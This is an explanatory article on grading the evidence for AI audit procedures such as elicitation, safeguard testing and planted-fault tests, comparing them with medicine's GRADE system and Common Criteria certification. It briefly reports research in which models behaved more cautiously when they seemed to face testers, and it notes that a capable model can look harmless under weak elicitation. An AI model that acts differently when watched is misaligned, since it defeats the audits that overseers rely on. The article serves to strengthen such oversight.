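# Grading the evidence behind each step of an AI audit

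## What an audit step is and what grading its evidence means

An AI audit is an independent check of an AI developer's safety and security claims, systems and practices against stated criteria. A developer might claim that its newest model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon, or that outsiders cannot steal the model. An outside team reviews the tests and records behind the claim, talks to the people involved, and reports whether the evidence supports it. Similarly, an accounting firm audits a company's books so that investors don't have to take the company's word for them.

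An audit step is one procedure within an AI audit, such as choosing the tests or interviewing staff. Guidance for auditors recommends many steps but seldom explains how anyone knows that a particular step works. Some steps are supported by experiments, while others rest on the judgement of experienced people or on similar practices in accounting or security testing. Grading the evidence means labelling each step with the kind of support it has.

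### Audits, evaluations and certificates

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit of the most capable ("frontier") AI as work in which outsiders verify a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks depend on deep access to information the company does not publish.

An evaluation is narrower than an audit. It reports how a model did on a set of tasks under fixed conditions. An auditor still has to find out whether the company released the same version of the model, whether a microbiology quiz is relevant to weapon-making, and whether managers acted on the result. Harm can also come from a model that a company uses only internally, or from poor security around it. Brundage and colleagues therefore hold that even rigorous evaluations cannot settle every safety claim on their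 own. They use the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of examining one part and drawing a conclusion about the whole.

Reports differ on whether "third-party assessment" includes auditing. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) uses the term for work by outsiders who assess, evaluate, audit or verify. A report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, leaves auditing out. The assessors it describes may check a developer's existing tests, apply their own methods, or provide expertise that the developer lacks. An assessor who only provides expertise is closer to a contractor than to an auditor.

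A certificate is an authorised body's statement that a product or organisation met a fixed standard. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a new American offering that joins SOC 2, an established examination of a company's controls, to a certificate called AIUC-1, with technical tests of AI agents and a retest every quarter. An audit can end in a certificate, but its main product is a report, which should cover what the auditors examined, what they left out and how they reached their conclusions. Desai, whose firm sells AI assurance, warns that customers may mistake a favourable report on a narrow question for an endorsement of the whole system.

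### Who now relies on audits

On 6 July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. The requirement begins on 1 January 2028 and applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. A company that skips the audit risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation. California and New York passed earlier laws on frontier AI that do not require audits. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, groups those laws and parts of the European Union's AI Act with rules under which developers assess and disclose their own risks.

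The Illinois auditor has to report whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, which requires the developer, among other duties, to follow the safety framework it has published. An auditor could truthfully report compliance even if that framework relies on tests that miss most faults. The Act also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but frontier AI has few of either. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reported in September 2026 that no standard exists for what a rigorous audit involves, and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that technical standards for capability evaluations are also missing.

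Other states are working on rules for who may audit. According to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an October 2026 survey by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, California has set up a register of AI auditors and a process for writing standards, and Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing scheme.

At the federal level, the commitment is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord with four layers of controls. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists them as internal controls on the models, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside check, and oversight by an independent committee of the board. Under the accord, each company is to engage an "independent external auditor or evaluator"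 for the outside check (quoted in *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, Free Press Journal, 2026), so a company could meet the commitment with something well short of an audit as defined above. Desai, who has a commercial interest in stricter rules, correctly objects that the accord doesn't define who qualifies or what independence requires.

In early December the companies agreed to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, with no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The auditors may therefore be in place a month before the standards they would use to check the controls.

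Developers can use the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary document from July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. With some exceptions, signatories agree to have independent outside evaluators test the models that pose the gravest risks.

### Ten steps

Audits differ, but most of what auditors do, or what people ask them to do, falls under ten headings.

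1. Fixing scope and claims. Auditor and developer write down which claims the audit will check, for which systems and which risks. Brundage and colleagues want auditing to cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of or tampering with models and data, and social effects such as addiction to AI.
2. Obtaining access. The auditors get hold of what they need: the model's internals, training records, governance papers, staff. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who told Krywko that he has audited around 30 AI companies, puts people first. In his view an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than an auditor with none.
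3. Choosing tests. The auditors pick or design tests that bear on the claims. The main worry is construct validity, which means that a test measures what its makers take it to measure. The Frontier Model Forum mentions "capture the flag" hacking exercises, which may show real offensive skill or only a knack for puzzles.
4. Elicitation. The auditors work to make the model show its full ability, with better prompts, more attempts, software tools or extra training. If they give up early, a capable model can look harmless.
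5. Testing safeguards. The auditors attack the refusals, filters and monitors that should block harmful use, with techniques that a malicious user might try.
6. Searching for hidden objectives. The auditors look for aims that a model pursues but does not reveal in ordinary use.
7. Scoring and statistics. The auditors decide what counts as success, how many runs to make and how to allow for chance. A model can answer the same question differently on two runs, and a small change of wording can shift a score, which matters most when the score lies near a danger threshold.
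8. Reviewing governance. The auditors check whether the company does what its policies prescribe, for example who can stop a release and what staff did after past incidents.
9. Securing auditor independence. Auditors disclose their financial ties and observe waiting periods before they move between audit work and industry jobs. In Illinois neither side may hold a financial interest in the other, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a law firm's summary.
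10. Reporting with an expiry condition. The auditors state their conclusions together with the assumptions behind them. Brundage and colleagues point out that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer changes the system. They want findings to lapse automatically once a key assumption fails.

The steps are numbered for reference, not in a strict order. Auditors have to establish their independence before they start, and they often go back to ask for more access after the first tests raise questions.

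### Findings, depth and procedures

Suppose an audit report concludes that a model cannot meaningfully help anyone develop a biological weapon. A reader could ask for three different grades.

A grade for an audit's finding reflects how sure we can be that the conclusion is true. Medicine has a developed system for this, based on certainty of evidence, which means how confident one can be that a measured effect is close to the true one. A grade for the depth of an audit depends on how much the auditors saw, how far they had to trust the company and how independent they were. The AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose are grades of this kind. Here we are concerned with grading the procedure. For an elicitation method, this means asking how often competent people who use it on a model with the dangerous ability bring that ability out.

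An audit can get different grades for its depth and its method. A team with complete access to a company might spend months on a search technique that nobody has ever tried on a model with a known fault, which would make the audit deep but its method untested. A shallow audit can still use a method whose logic is short and checkable. For example, a team might only rerun one of the developer's own tests, with the same prompts and scoring, and catch an error in the original.

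A finding can also be solid when the procedure behind it is weak. If an auditor gets a model to write working attack code by luck and persistence, the fault exists, and other people can confirm it by looking at the code. When auditors find nothing, however, the conclusion depends on the procedure. The Frontier Model Forum lists "treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence" among the common flaws in safety reasoning. Absence of evidence can be good evidence of absence, as when a working smoke alarm stays silent, but we need to know how likely the procedure was to detect a fault if there was one.

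### Three labels

The labels below are this reference's working definitions. They do not come from a law or an existing standard.

- Empirically validated: independent tests, in conditions close to real audits, have shown that the step does its job, and the testers have measured its error rates.
- Partially supported: someone has tested the step, but only once, on small samples, on artificial cases or in another field.
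- Heuristic: the step rests on expert judgement, analogy or agreement, and nobody has tested whether it works.

The top label is deliberately hard to earn. It requires independent tests because the inventors of a method tend to try it on cases that suit it. It requires realistic conditions because of indirectness, the gap between the setting where researchers gathered the evidence and the setting where auditors use it. For example, a technique that finds a fault in a small model built for an experiment may fail on a commercial model many times larger. It requires error rates because a method said to "work" might find nine faults in ten or only three in ten.

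A step labeled "heuristic" may still be right. Chiodo also argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, since otherwise nobody can audit that role's work. This is a sensible argument from someone with experience, and auditors may do well to follow it, but it remains a heuristic until someone compares teams that match the developer's roles with teams that do not. A step that good tests have shown to fail gets none of the three labels and should be removed from the protocol.

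A label also depends on what the step is used for. For example, hacking exercises might be validated for ranking models by puzzle-solving ability but still be heuristic for predicting damage to a real company's network.

Some of the ten steps, such as access, independence and reporting, do not detect faults themselves. These steps do their job if they improve the rest of the audit, for example if auditors with deeper access find more faults or auditors without financial ties report bad news more often. Researchers can test this too, by comparing audits with and without the step, but it takes more audits than testing a detection method directly.

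### What a clean result is worth

Two numbers describe how well a detection procedure works. Its sensitivity, s, is the share of faults it finds. Its false positive rate, f, is the share of sound cases in which it reports a fault. A procedure with s = 0.75 and f = 0.05 catches three faulty systems in four and raises a false alarm on one sound system in twenty.

Let p be the probability, before the audit, that the system has the fault. The procedure then comes back clean. This can happen in two ways. Either the fault is there and the procedure missed it, which has probability p(1 − s), or there is no fault and no false alarm, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − f). The chance that the fault is there despite the clean result is the share of the total that comes from misses:

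p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

In an invented case with p = 0.2 and f = 0.05, 200 of 1,000 systems have the fault and 800 are sound, and 760 of the sound ones pass. The number of faulty systems that pass depends on s.

| Sensitivity | Faulty systems that pass | Sound systems that pass | Chance that a system with a clean result has the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 50 | 760 | 50/810, about 6% |
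| 0.3 | 140 | 760 | 140/900, about 16% |
| 0 | 200 | 760 | 200/960, about 21% |

In the top row, a clean result lowers the probability of a fault from 20% to about 6%. In the middle row, it lowers the probability only a little. In the bottom row, it raises the probability very slightly, because the procedure only ever flags sound systems. When s = f, a clean result leaves the probability at exactly 20%. All three audits could lead to the same statement in a report, "we found no evidence of the fault". If the auditor does not know s, neither the auditor nor the regulator who reads the report can tell which row applies.

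The false positive rate matters much less here. If f rises from 0.05 to 0.2 while s stays at 0.75, the remaining probability only rises from about 6% to about 7%. The higher rate does make alarms less reliable, since only 150 of 310 are real, compared with 150 of 190 at the lower rate. But auditors can investigate an alarm to find out whether it is real, whereas a miss gives them nothing to investigate.

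The starting probability is itself a matter of judgement, so two readers can agree on everything about the method and still disagree about whether to release the model. Someone who starts at even odds and uses the good procedure (s = 0.75) ends at 21%, and so does someone who starts at 20% and uses the useless one.

One remedy for low sensitivity is to run a second procedure. If two procedures each have s = 0.3 and f = 0.05, and their errors are independent, two clean results leave about a 12% chance of a fault, compared with 16% after one. If both miss the same faults and raise the same false alarms, the second adds nothing. AI audits may have this problem. Krywko reports that researchers at the non-profit lab Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who the models were told they were talking to. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when told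 the user worked at an AI lab. If a model behaves better for anyone who looks like a tester, two teams of testers may miss the same faults.

Past audits cannot supply the missing value of s. Counting misses requires knowing which systems were faulty, and when an audit of a real model comes back clean, nobody knows whether there was a fault to find. Researchers get around this with planted-fault tests, in which they put a known fault into a system and see whether auditors find it. But a small number of trials gives an imprecise estimate. If auditors find three out of four planted faults, the best estimate of s is 0.75, but the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.19 to 0.99. Using those two values in the formula, with p and f as before, the risk remaining after a clean result ranges from almost none to about 17%.

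## Medicine: how GRADE rates evidence and recommendations separately

To writers of medical guidelines, a sensitivity estimate that could lie anywhere from 0.19 to 0.99 is imprecise evidence. They use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which has one procedure for judging how far to trust such evidence and another for deciding what to recommend based on it. More than 120 organisations from over 20 countries have endorsed or use GRADE, according to the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?*.

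### Rankings by study design

Before GRADE, guideline writers ranked evidence by the kind of study it came from. A Canadian task force published an influential ranking in 1979, together with a review of whether doctors could prevent 78 conditions. An encyclopedia entry, *Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care*, recounts that the task force also advised doctors to abandon the undefined "annual checkup". By 2000 its levels, as printed in *Methodology of the Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care* (2000), were these:

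- I: at least one well-designed randomised controlled trial, in which chance decides who gets the treatment.
- II-1: well-designed controlled trials without randomisation.
- II-2: cohort or case-control studies, in which researchers compare treated and untreated people, or sick and healthy ones, without choosing who gets the treatment.
- II-3: comparisons between times or places, including dramatic results without a control group.
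- III: opinions of respected authorities, descriptive studies and reports of expert committees.

The Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine followed in 1998 with a finer scale. It ran from 1a (a systematic review of randomised trials with consistent results) down to 5 (expert opinion), and had separate columns for treatment, prognosis and diagnosis.

Rankings like these are quick to apply but too crude. A small trial that lost track of many of its patients could outrank a careful study of 50,000 people. The levels also describe only the best study available, while a decision should depend on all the studies. If one good trial finds a benefit and three others find none, the evidence still counts as level I.

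The Canadian task force also gave each recommendation one of five grades, which combined the quality of the evidence with the direction of the advice. If the evidence was poor, the condition got the middle grade regardless of the panel's view of the practice, and the panel could recommend the practice only "on other grounds". Other organisations built their own scales. *Guidelines for guideline developers* notes that there were more than 60 scales by 2002, so a reader who saw a "B" had to find out which scale it came from. The GRADE Working Group began in 2000 as an informal attempt to replace these scales with one system.

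### Rating the certainty of evidence

After two decades, GRADE's guidance had become outdated and badly organised. *Why Core GRADE is needed* (Guyatt, 2025) introduces a seven-part *BMJ* series that condenses it. Gordon Guyatt, a professor at McMaster University in Canada, leads the group behind the series, and the account below mostly follows it.

Raters begin with a question that specifies a population, an intervention, a comparison and an outcome. They then choose a threshold for the treatment's effect. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives two options: no effect, or the smallest difference that patients would consider important. Certainty is the raters' confidence that the true effect lies on a particular side of that threshold. They rate each outcome separately, so the evidence on a blood thinner might have high certainty for strokes and low certainty for bleeding.

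| Certainty | Evidence that starts here | Recommended wording |
|---|---|---|
| High | Randomised trials | The treatment improves the outcome |
| Moderate | None | The treatment likely improves the outcome |
| Low | Observational studies | The treatment may improve the outcome |
| Very low | None | We are very uncertain whether it does |

Observational studies start two levels lower because people who receive a treatment usually differ from people who don't, in ways that statistical adjustment cannot fully correct for. Raters then move down from the starting level for any of five reasons.

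**Risk of bias** covers flaws in how researchers ran the studies, such as letting patients know which treatment they were getting. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has raters sort the studies into low and high risk. If the high-risk studies carry more than about 55% or 65% of the statistical weight, raters usually lower the rating one level. If the low-risk studies carry enough weight, raters compare the two groups' results. For example, in a review of steroids for pneumonia, three low-risk trials with 1,288 patients found that steroids shortened the hospital stay by 1 day, while six high-risk trials with 359 patients found a reduction of 4.4 days. The reviewers relied on the low-risk trials alone and did not lower the rating.

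**Inconsistency** means that the studies disagree and nobody can explain why.

**Imprecision** depends on the confidence interval. In another analysis of steroids for pneumonia, the trials showed 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with a 95% interval from 52 fewer to 6 fewer. If patients would consider 5 fewer deaths important, the whole interval lies beyond that threshold and the rating does not change. If the threshold is 10, the interval crosses it and raters move down one level. They usually move down two when the interval includes both an important benefit and an important harm. By analogy, raters should also move the evidence for an audit method down two levels when the interval for the method's sensitivity runs from 0.19 to 0.99.

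**Publication bias** means that studies with disappointing results never appear. Guyatt and colleagues cite 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency judged 38 of them positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the 36 it judged negative or questionable, 22 were not published, 11 were published as positive, and three were published with their disappointing results. Raters should be suspicious when all the available studies are small and industry has paid for most of them. Suspicion is also reasonable when only the inventors of an audit method have published tests of it.

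**Indirectness** is a mismatch between the question and the studies. Of the reasons to lower a rating, it matters most for AI audits. Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 5*, check for it in all four parts of the question. A difference in population seldom lowers the rating, because experience shows that a treatment's relative effect rarely varies much between groups of patients. A difference in outcome often lowers it. Many trials measure a surrogate, such as bone density, instead of an outcome patients care about, such as fractures. Relying on bone density may lower the rating by one level, while relying on blood calcium and phosphate, a much weaker guide to fractures, lowers it by two.

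Whether evidence is direct depends on who is using it. In a trial of more than 84,000 people in Norway, Poland and Sweden, researchers invited some of them to have a colonoscopy to look for bowel cancer. The invitation reduced cancer by 18%, or about 2 cases per 1,000 people over ten years, but many of those invited never came. An analysis of the Norwegian participants estimated a reduction of 45%, or about 6 per 1,000, among people who had the examination. A health minister planning a programme of invitations can use the 18% directly. For a patient who has already decided to attend, the 18% is indirect evidence, and the 45% is more direct but carries a higher risk of bias.

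AI auditors don't have the experience that lets doctors ignore most differences between patient populations. Nobody has tested the same audit method on enough models to know whether its error rates carry over from one to another, so a change of model should lower an auditor's confidence more readily than a change of patients lowers a doctor's.

Raters can also move observational evidence up if the studies have no other serious flaws. A relative risk above 2 or below 0.5 may earn one level, and a relative risk above 5 or below 0.2 may earn two, because hidden differences between groups are unlikely to produce effects that large. A review found that the odds of sudden infant death were 4.46 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for babies who slept on their backs, which Guyatt and colleagues consider worth one level. Raters can also move evidence up for a dose-response gradient,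 in which more of the treatment produces more of the effect, but they have to be careful because a gradient can have another cause. Several studies found that people who drank more coffee had more pancreatic cancer, but the cause turned out to be smoking, since heavy smokers also drank more coffee. The full version of GRADE, but not the 2025 series, also lets raters move evidence up when studies found an effect even though all the plausible remaining biases would have hidden it.

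### Choosing the strength of a recommendation

A guideline panel uses these ratings to decide, as a separate step, whether to recommend for or against a treatment and whether to do so strongly or conditionally. *Methodological challenges in appraising evidence on diagnostic testing for WHO guidelines* (Chou, Easterbrook and Hellard, 2017) explains that the World Health Organization (WHO) expects people to follow a strong recommendation in most circumstances and to adapt a conditional one to the patient or setting.

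*Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025) is the last paper in the series. According to a summary circulated by HIFA, a health information network, its main rule is that a recommendation is strong when the desirable consequences clearly outweigh the undesirable ones, and otherwise conditional. High or moderate certainty typically supports a strong recommendation, and low or very low certainty leads to a conditional one. Panels also consider what patients value and, for decisions about whole populations, cost, feasibility and fairness.

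Certainty and strength can come apart in both directions. Doctors may be certain that a cancer drug prolongs life and equally certain that it causes severe side effects, in which case the choice depends on the patient and the recommendation is conditional. In the other direction, MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence*, a help page for guideline writers, describes five situations in which a panel may give strong advice on weak evidence:

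- A treatment may save lives in a life-threatening situation, and its side effects are tolerable.
- The benefit is uncertain but the harm is well established.
- Two options seem to work equally well, and one is clearly safer or cheaper.
- Two options certainly work equally well, and one may be more harmful.
- A treatment may cause catastrophic harm.

In all five cases, the panel would have little to regret if later evidence proved it wrong. For example, the WHO strongly recommended the antiviral drug oseltamivir for bird flu based on indirect evidence from seasonal flu, because bird flu killed a large share of patients and doctors had no effective alternative.

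Anyone who labels audit steps should also rate the evidence for a step separately from the strength of the recommendation, because a single grade would hide cases where the two differ. A heuristic step may deserve a strong recommendation if it takes little effort and could prevent a catastrophe, while a validated step may be optional if it takes months and answers a minor question.

Some advice doesn't need a rating. Surgeons should check a patient's identity before they operate, and nobody will run a trial in which half of them skip this check. GRADE calls such advice a good practice statement. In *Guideline panels should seldom make good practice statements* (2016), Guyatt and colleagues set conditions to stop panels from using the category to avoid rating evidence. The message has to be necessary and actionable, its net benefit has to be large and beyond serious doubt, and the panel has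 to write down the reasoning that supports it. Formally collecting the evidence should also be a poor use of the panel's time. Panels can test a statement by checking whether its opposite sounds absurd. In *Good or best practice statements*, Dewidar, Lotfi and Langendam propose a way to apply this guidance.

In an AI audit, the instruction "Name the version of the model that you tested" would pass the check. "Include an expert for every role in the development team" would fail, because a reasonable person could prefer a smaller team. The category is useful for audits because without it, a protocol would label some of its most obvious instructions "heuristic", which would make them look doubtful.

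### One recommendation from start to finish

During the covid-19 pandemic, the WHO had to judge the same drugs twice. The drugs, casirivimab with imdevimab and sotrovimab on its own, are laboratory-made antibodies that neutralise the virus by attaching to its spike protein. Guyatt and colleagues discuss the case in their paper on indirectness.

In the first round, the population was patients infected with the virus then circulating, the intervention was antibody treatment, the comparison was care without it, and a key outcome was death. The evidence came from randomised trials, so it started at high certainty. The trials ran in 2020 and 2021 on people infected with the same virus, so the populations matched. Fewer patients died with the treatment, and the WHO recommended the drugs.

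Then the omicron variant took over, with a changed spike protein. This changed the population in the question, because patients now carried a virus that no trial of the drugs had covered. The trials were no more biased than before, and their results were just as consistent and precise. Raters would usually assume that the effect was the same, but laboratory experiments showed that the antibodies neutralised the new variants much less well, which gave a specific reason to expect a smaller effect. The panel concluded that the trials had become very indirect evidence about the outcomes that mattered. For indirectness alone, raters can lower the rating by two levels, which is enough to take a trial from high to low.

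Low certainty would normally lead to a conditional recommendation, but the panel recommended strongly against the drugs because it judged them very unlikely to work against the new variants. Of the five situations above, this most resembles the one where the benefit is uncertain and the drawbacks are known, since patients would still bear the cost and burden of treatment.

### Tests and diagnoses

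Most of GRADE's methods were designed for treatments, but an audit step that looks for a fault is more like a diagnostic test. *GRADE guidelines* (Schünemann, Mustafa et al., 2020) describes two ways to evaluate a test.

In the better design, researchers randomly assign patients to different tests, let doctors act on the results, and compare how the patients fare. Researchers have run such trials of BNP, a blood test that helps detect heart failure in people who arrive at an emergency department short of breath. Patients who had the test spent less time in hospital and cost less to treat than those who did not, and deaths and complications were no more common among them.

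Researchers usually measure only a test's accuracy. They give the same patients the new test and a reference test, the best available way to establish the diagnosis, and count the errors. They have to infer that greater accuracy will improve health. For kidney stones, a CT scan misses fewer cases than the older X-ray method. But the stones that only CT finds tend to be small and more likely to pass without treatment. No trials show whether treating people with such stones helps, so the value of finding them remains uncertain.

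A well-designed accuracy study therefore starts at high certainty about how accurate a test is. The same study on its own usually provides low or very low certainty about whether doctors should use the test, because accuracy is a surrogate for health. *Health technology assessment of diagnostic tests* found that all seven organisations it examined preferred direct evidence about health, but such evidence often doesn't exist.

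How much a panel discounts evidence about a test's accuracy depends on what happens after the test. Chou and colleagues describe how the WHO wrote its first guidelines on testing for hepatitis B and C without any direct evidence about health outcomes. The panel accepted accuracy as a reasonable surrogate because effective treatments exist, patients generally accept them, and the tests do little harm. But it rated the evidence for recommending one hepatitis C test as moderate, even though the accuracy studies were consistent, precise and free of serious limitations. The test was slightly less accurate than the alternative, and nobody knew how much the extra errors would affect patients.

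An AI audit procedure could therefore have excellent measured error rates and still provide only indirect evidence that audits prevent harm. Preventing harm also requires someone at the company to act on the finding, and a repair that works. The label "empirically validated", as defined earlier, covers only accuracy.

Schünemann and colleagues also set conditions for a good accuracy study. Researchers should enrol people whose diagnosis is in real doubt, preferably everyone who arrives or a random sample of them. If they compare severely ill patients with healthy volunteers, the test will look more accurate than it is. All participants should have the reference test, and the people who interpret one test shouldn't know the result of the other. A planted-fault test for AI can easily break the first condition by comparing a model that has a glaring fault with one that has no planted fault.

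### What the grades revealed

In *Scientific Evidence Underlying the ACC/AHA Clinical Practice Guidelines*, Tricoci, Allen and colleagues (2009) counted the evidence grades in the main American guidelines on heart disease, which use their own scale instead of GRADE. Level A means several randomised trials or a meta-analysis of them, and level C means expert opinion, case studies or standard practice. Of the 2,711 recommendations in 16 guidelines, 314 (12%) had level A and 1,246 (46%) had level C. Even in the firmest class, which covers things doctors should do, only 245 of 1,305 recommendations (19%) had level A.

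Ten years later, Fanaroff, Califf and colleagues (2019), in *Levels of Evidence Supporting American College of Cardiology/American Heart Association and European Society of Cardiology Guidelines*, looked at 26 American guidelines with 2,930 recommendations and found 8.5% at level A and 41.5% at level C. The share at level A had not risen since earlier versions of the same guidelines. Cardiology is among the fields with the most trials, so grading evidently does not cause people to produce the missing evidence. The low share at level A is not all bad news, because many recommendations cover matters that nobody would want to test in a trial, and new ones often concern rare situations for which a trial would be hard to run.

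The WHO uses GRADE, so researchers could check whether its panels followed the rules. Alexander, Bero and colleagues (2014), in *World Health Organization recommendations are often strong based on low confidence in effect estimates*, examined 43 guidelines from 2007 to 2012. Of 456 recommendations, 289 were strong, and 160 of those (55%) rested on evidence of low or very low certainty. In a 2016 follow-up, Alexander and colleagues judged that only about one in six of the 160 fitted any of the five situations that can justify strong advice on weak evidence. Some of the others were actually good practice statements, but nearly half of the 160 should have been conditional.

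Panels often give firmer advice than their evidence supports, even under a scheme with rules against it. The WHO published its ratings of evidence and recommendations separately, so outsiders could find and debate individual mismatches that a single letter grade would have concealed.

### How well raters agree

A rating is not much use if it depends on who does the rating. Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (2013), in *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence of quantitative evidence syntheses*, asked 10 students of research methods and 15 members of the GRADE Working Group to rate the evidence for 16 outcomes, first by overall impression and then with the GRADE criteria. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, reliability rose from 0.31 to 0.66 among the students and from 0.27 to 0.72 among the members. The structure helps, and with it the students did nearly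 as well as the members. But all the raters had completed two training exercises beforehand, several of the researchers belonged to the group that developed GRADE, and 16 outcomes is a small sample. By the labels used here, GRADE's reliability is partially supported.

Some of the judgements that go into a rating vary more between raters. Guyatt and colleagues report low agreement between users of RoB 2, a leading tool for assessing bias in trials. Review teams also differ on how many flaws make a study "high risk". In their examples, one team required one flaw, another two and a third three. Guyatt and colleagues accept a threshold of one or two and doubt anything higher, but they concede that nobody knows how often a risk of bias turns into actual bias, and that nobody is likely to find out. They don't treat rating as mechanical, and *Core GRADE*, Clarity Research's set of answers to users,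 says the ratings are meant to reflect the raters' "educated, thoughtful gestalts".

Agreement also doesn't show that the ratings are right. A high rating should mean that later studies will seldom overturn the estimate. Gartlehner, Dobrescu and colleagues tested this in *The predictive validity of quality of evidence grades for the stability of effect estimates was low* (2016) by comparing the grades of earlier bodies of evidence with the results once more studies had come in. They found that the grades were a weak guide to which estimates would hold. Their study used a variant of GRADE from an American research programme, so it is slightly indirect evidence about GRADE itself. Still, anyone who designs labels for AI audits should plan to check whether different people assign the same label and whether steps with better labels perform better.

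### The objection from mechanism

Philosophers of science have criticised the starting levels. John Worrall, in *Why There's No Cause to Randomize* (2007), denies that randomised trials have a special status. Random assignment balances the two groups only on average over many imagined repetitions, so the groups in any single trial can differ in some respect that nobody measured. Randomisation does reliably stop doctors from choosing who gets the treatment, but researchers can achieve that by other means.

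Worrall has also raised an ethical objection to insisting on trials, citing ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood of newborns whose lungs have failed. About four in five such babies died under conventional treatment, while most survived on ECMO. The machine did the job of the lungs while they recovered, so doctors also understood why it worked. Researchers nevertheless ran a randomised trial, published in 1985, in which all eleven babies given ECMO lived and the one given conventional treatment died.

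GRADE partly addresses this by allowing large effects to raise a rating. A fall in deaths from 80% to 20% is a relative risk of 0.25, enough to raise the rating one level. However, comparisons with past patients normally drop to very low certainty, and evidence already rated down for bias does not qualify for rating up. Guyatt and colleagues leave room for judgement, accepting that some treatments, such as insulin for a diabetic emergency or dialysis for kidney failure, changed the outlook so completely that nobody saw a need for a formal study.

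Nancy Cartwright objects in *A philosopher's view of the long road from RCTs to effectiveness* (2011) that a trial shows that a treatment works somewhere, but a decision-maker needs to know whether it will work here, which takes knowledge of how the treatment produces its effect. She and Jeremy Hardie give an example from nutrition policy in *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012). A programme that taught mothers about feeding had worked in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, but a similar one in Bangladesh had little success because in many families there the men did the shopping and the mother-in-law controlled the food.

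GRADE deals with this problem under indirectness, and in the antibody case knowledge of mechanism was enough to set aside good trials. But Guyatt and colleagues consider reasoning from mechanism less secure than direct evidence, and past cases support their view. In the 1980s doctors prescribed encainide and flecainide to people who had survived a heart attack. Irregular heartbeats predicted death and the drugs suppressed them, so the mechanism looked sound. But in the trial that Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) reported in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, against 26 of 743 on placebo. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, doctors turned to hydroxychloroquine and ivermectin because of indirect evidence, and Guyatt and colleagues call the enthusiasm misguided.

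Part of the disagreement remains. The *BMJ* series assigns starting levels to trials and observational studies but none to evidence about mechanism, which can only affect how raters apply other evidence. That rule is defensible for drugs, because the body is complicated and plausible explanations of how a drug works often fail. It would be too strict for audit steps whose workings people can inspect completely. If an auditor compares a model file's digital fingerprint with that of the released version, a match is convincing for mathematical reasons, and a trial would add little. Predicting what a large neural network will do in an unfamiliar situation is much more like predicting the effect of a drug.

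## Security certification: Common Criteria levels and the password-expiry rule

Computer security has had a grading scheme for about 25 years in Common Criteria, an international standard for checking the security of products such as smart cards, firewalls and operating systems. Its best-known grades run from 1 to 7 and describe how thoroughly someone examined the product, though buyers often read them as security scores.

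### How an evaluation works

A company that wants a certificate starts by writing a security target. This document identifies the product, specifies which parts of it the evaluators will examine, and describes the threats and setting the company assumes. It also lists two kinds of requirements. Functional requirements cover what the product must do, such as encrypt stored data. Assurance requirements cover how much evidence the company must provide and how closely the evaluators must examine it. Many companies base their security target on a protection profile, a ready-made template for one class of product.

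The company then collects its evidence: design documents, manuals, records of its own tests and, at the higher levels, source code. According to *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019), it submits this evidence to a private testing laboratory together with the security target. The laboratory checks that the evidence matches the security target, runs its own tests and searches for vulnerabilities. A national body, such as the BSI in Germany, oversees the work and issues the certificate with a public report. Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) point out in *sec-certs* that the process can take months or years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. They also note that the company pays the laboratory, which gives the laboratory a reason to be lenient.

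A certificate covers only what the security target covers. One network camera was certified on the assumption that attackers could not connect a device to its local network, so the evaluators probably never tested the network connection. A version of Windows was certified in 2004 on the assumption that its users were well managed and not hostile. Neither certificate was false, but a buyer who hadn't read the security target could easily have thought the certificate covered the whole product in ordinary use. The first of the ten audit steps, fixing scope and claims, carries the same risk that readers will think the audit covered more than it did.

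### What the seven levels grade

The levels are called Evaluation Assurance Levels (EALs). CEN's *EN ISO/IEC 15408-5:2023*, the European edition of the relevant part of the standard, describes them as predefined packages of requirements. Each package includes a level on a separate five-point scale for vulnerability analysis, known as AVA_VAN.

| Level | Official name | Main additions to the examination | Vulnerability analysis |
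|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | Description of the interfaces, manuals, some tests by the laboratory | 1 |
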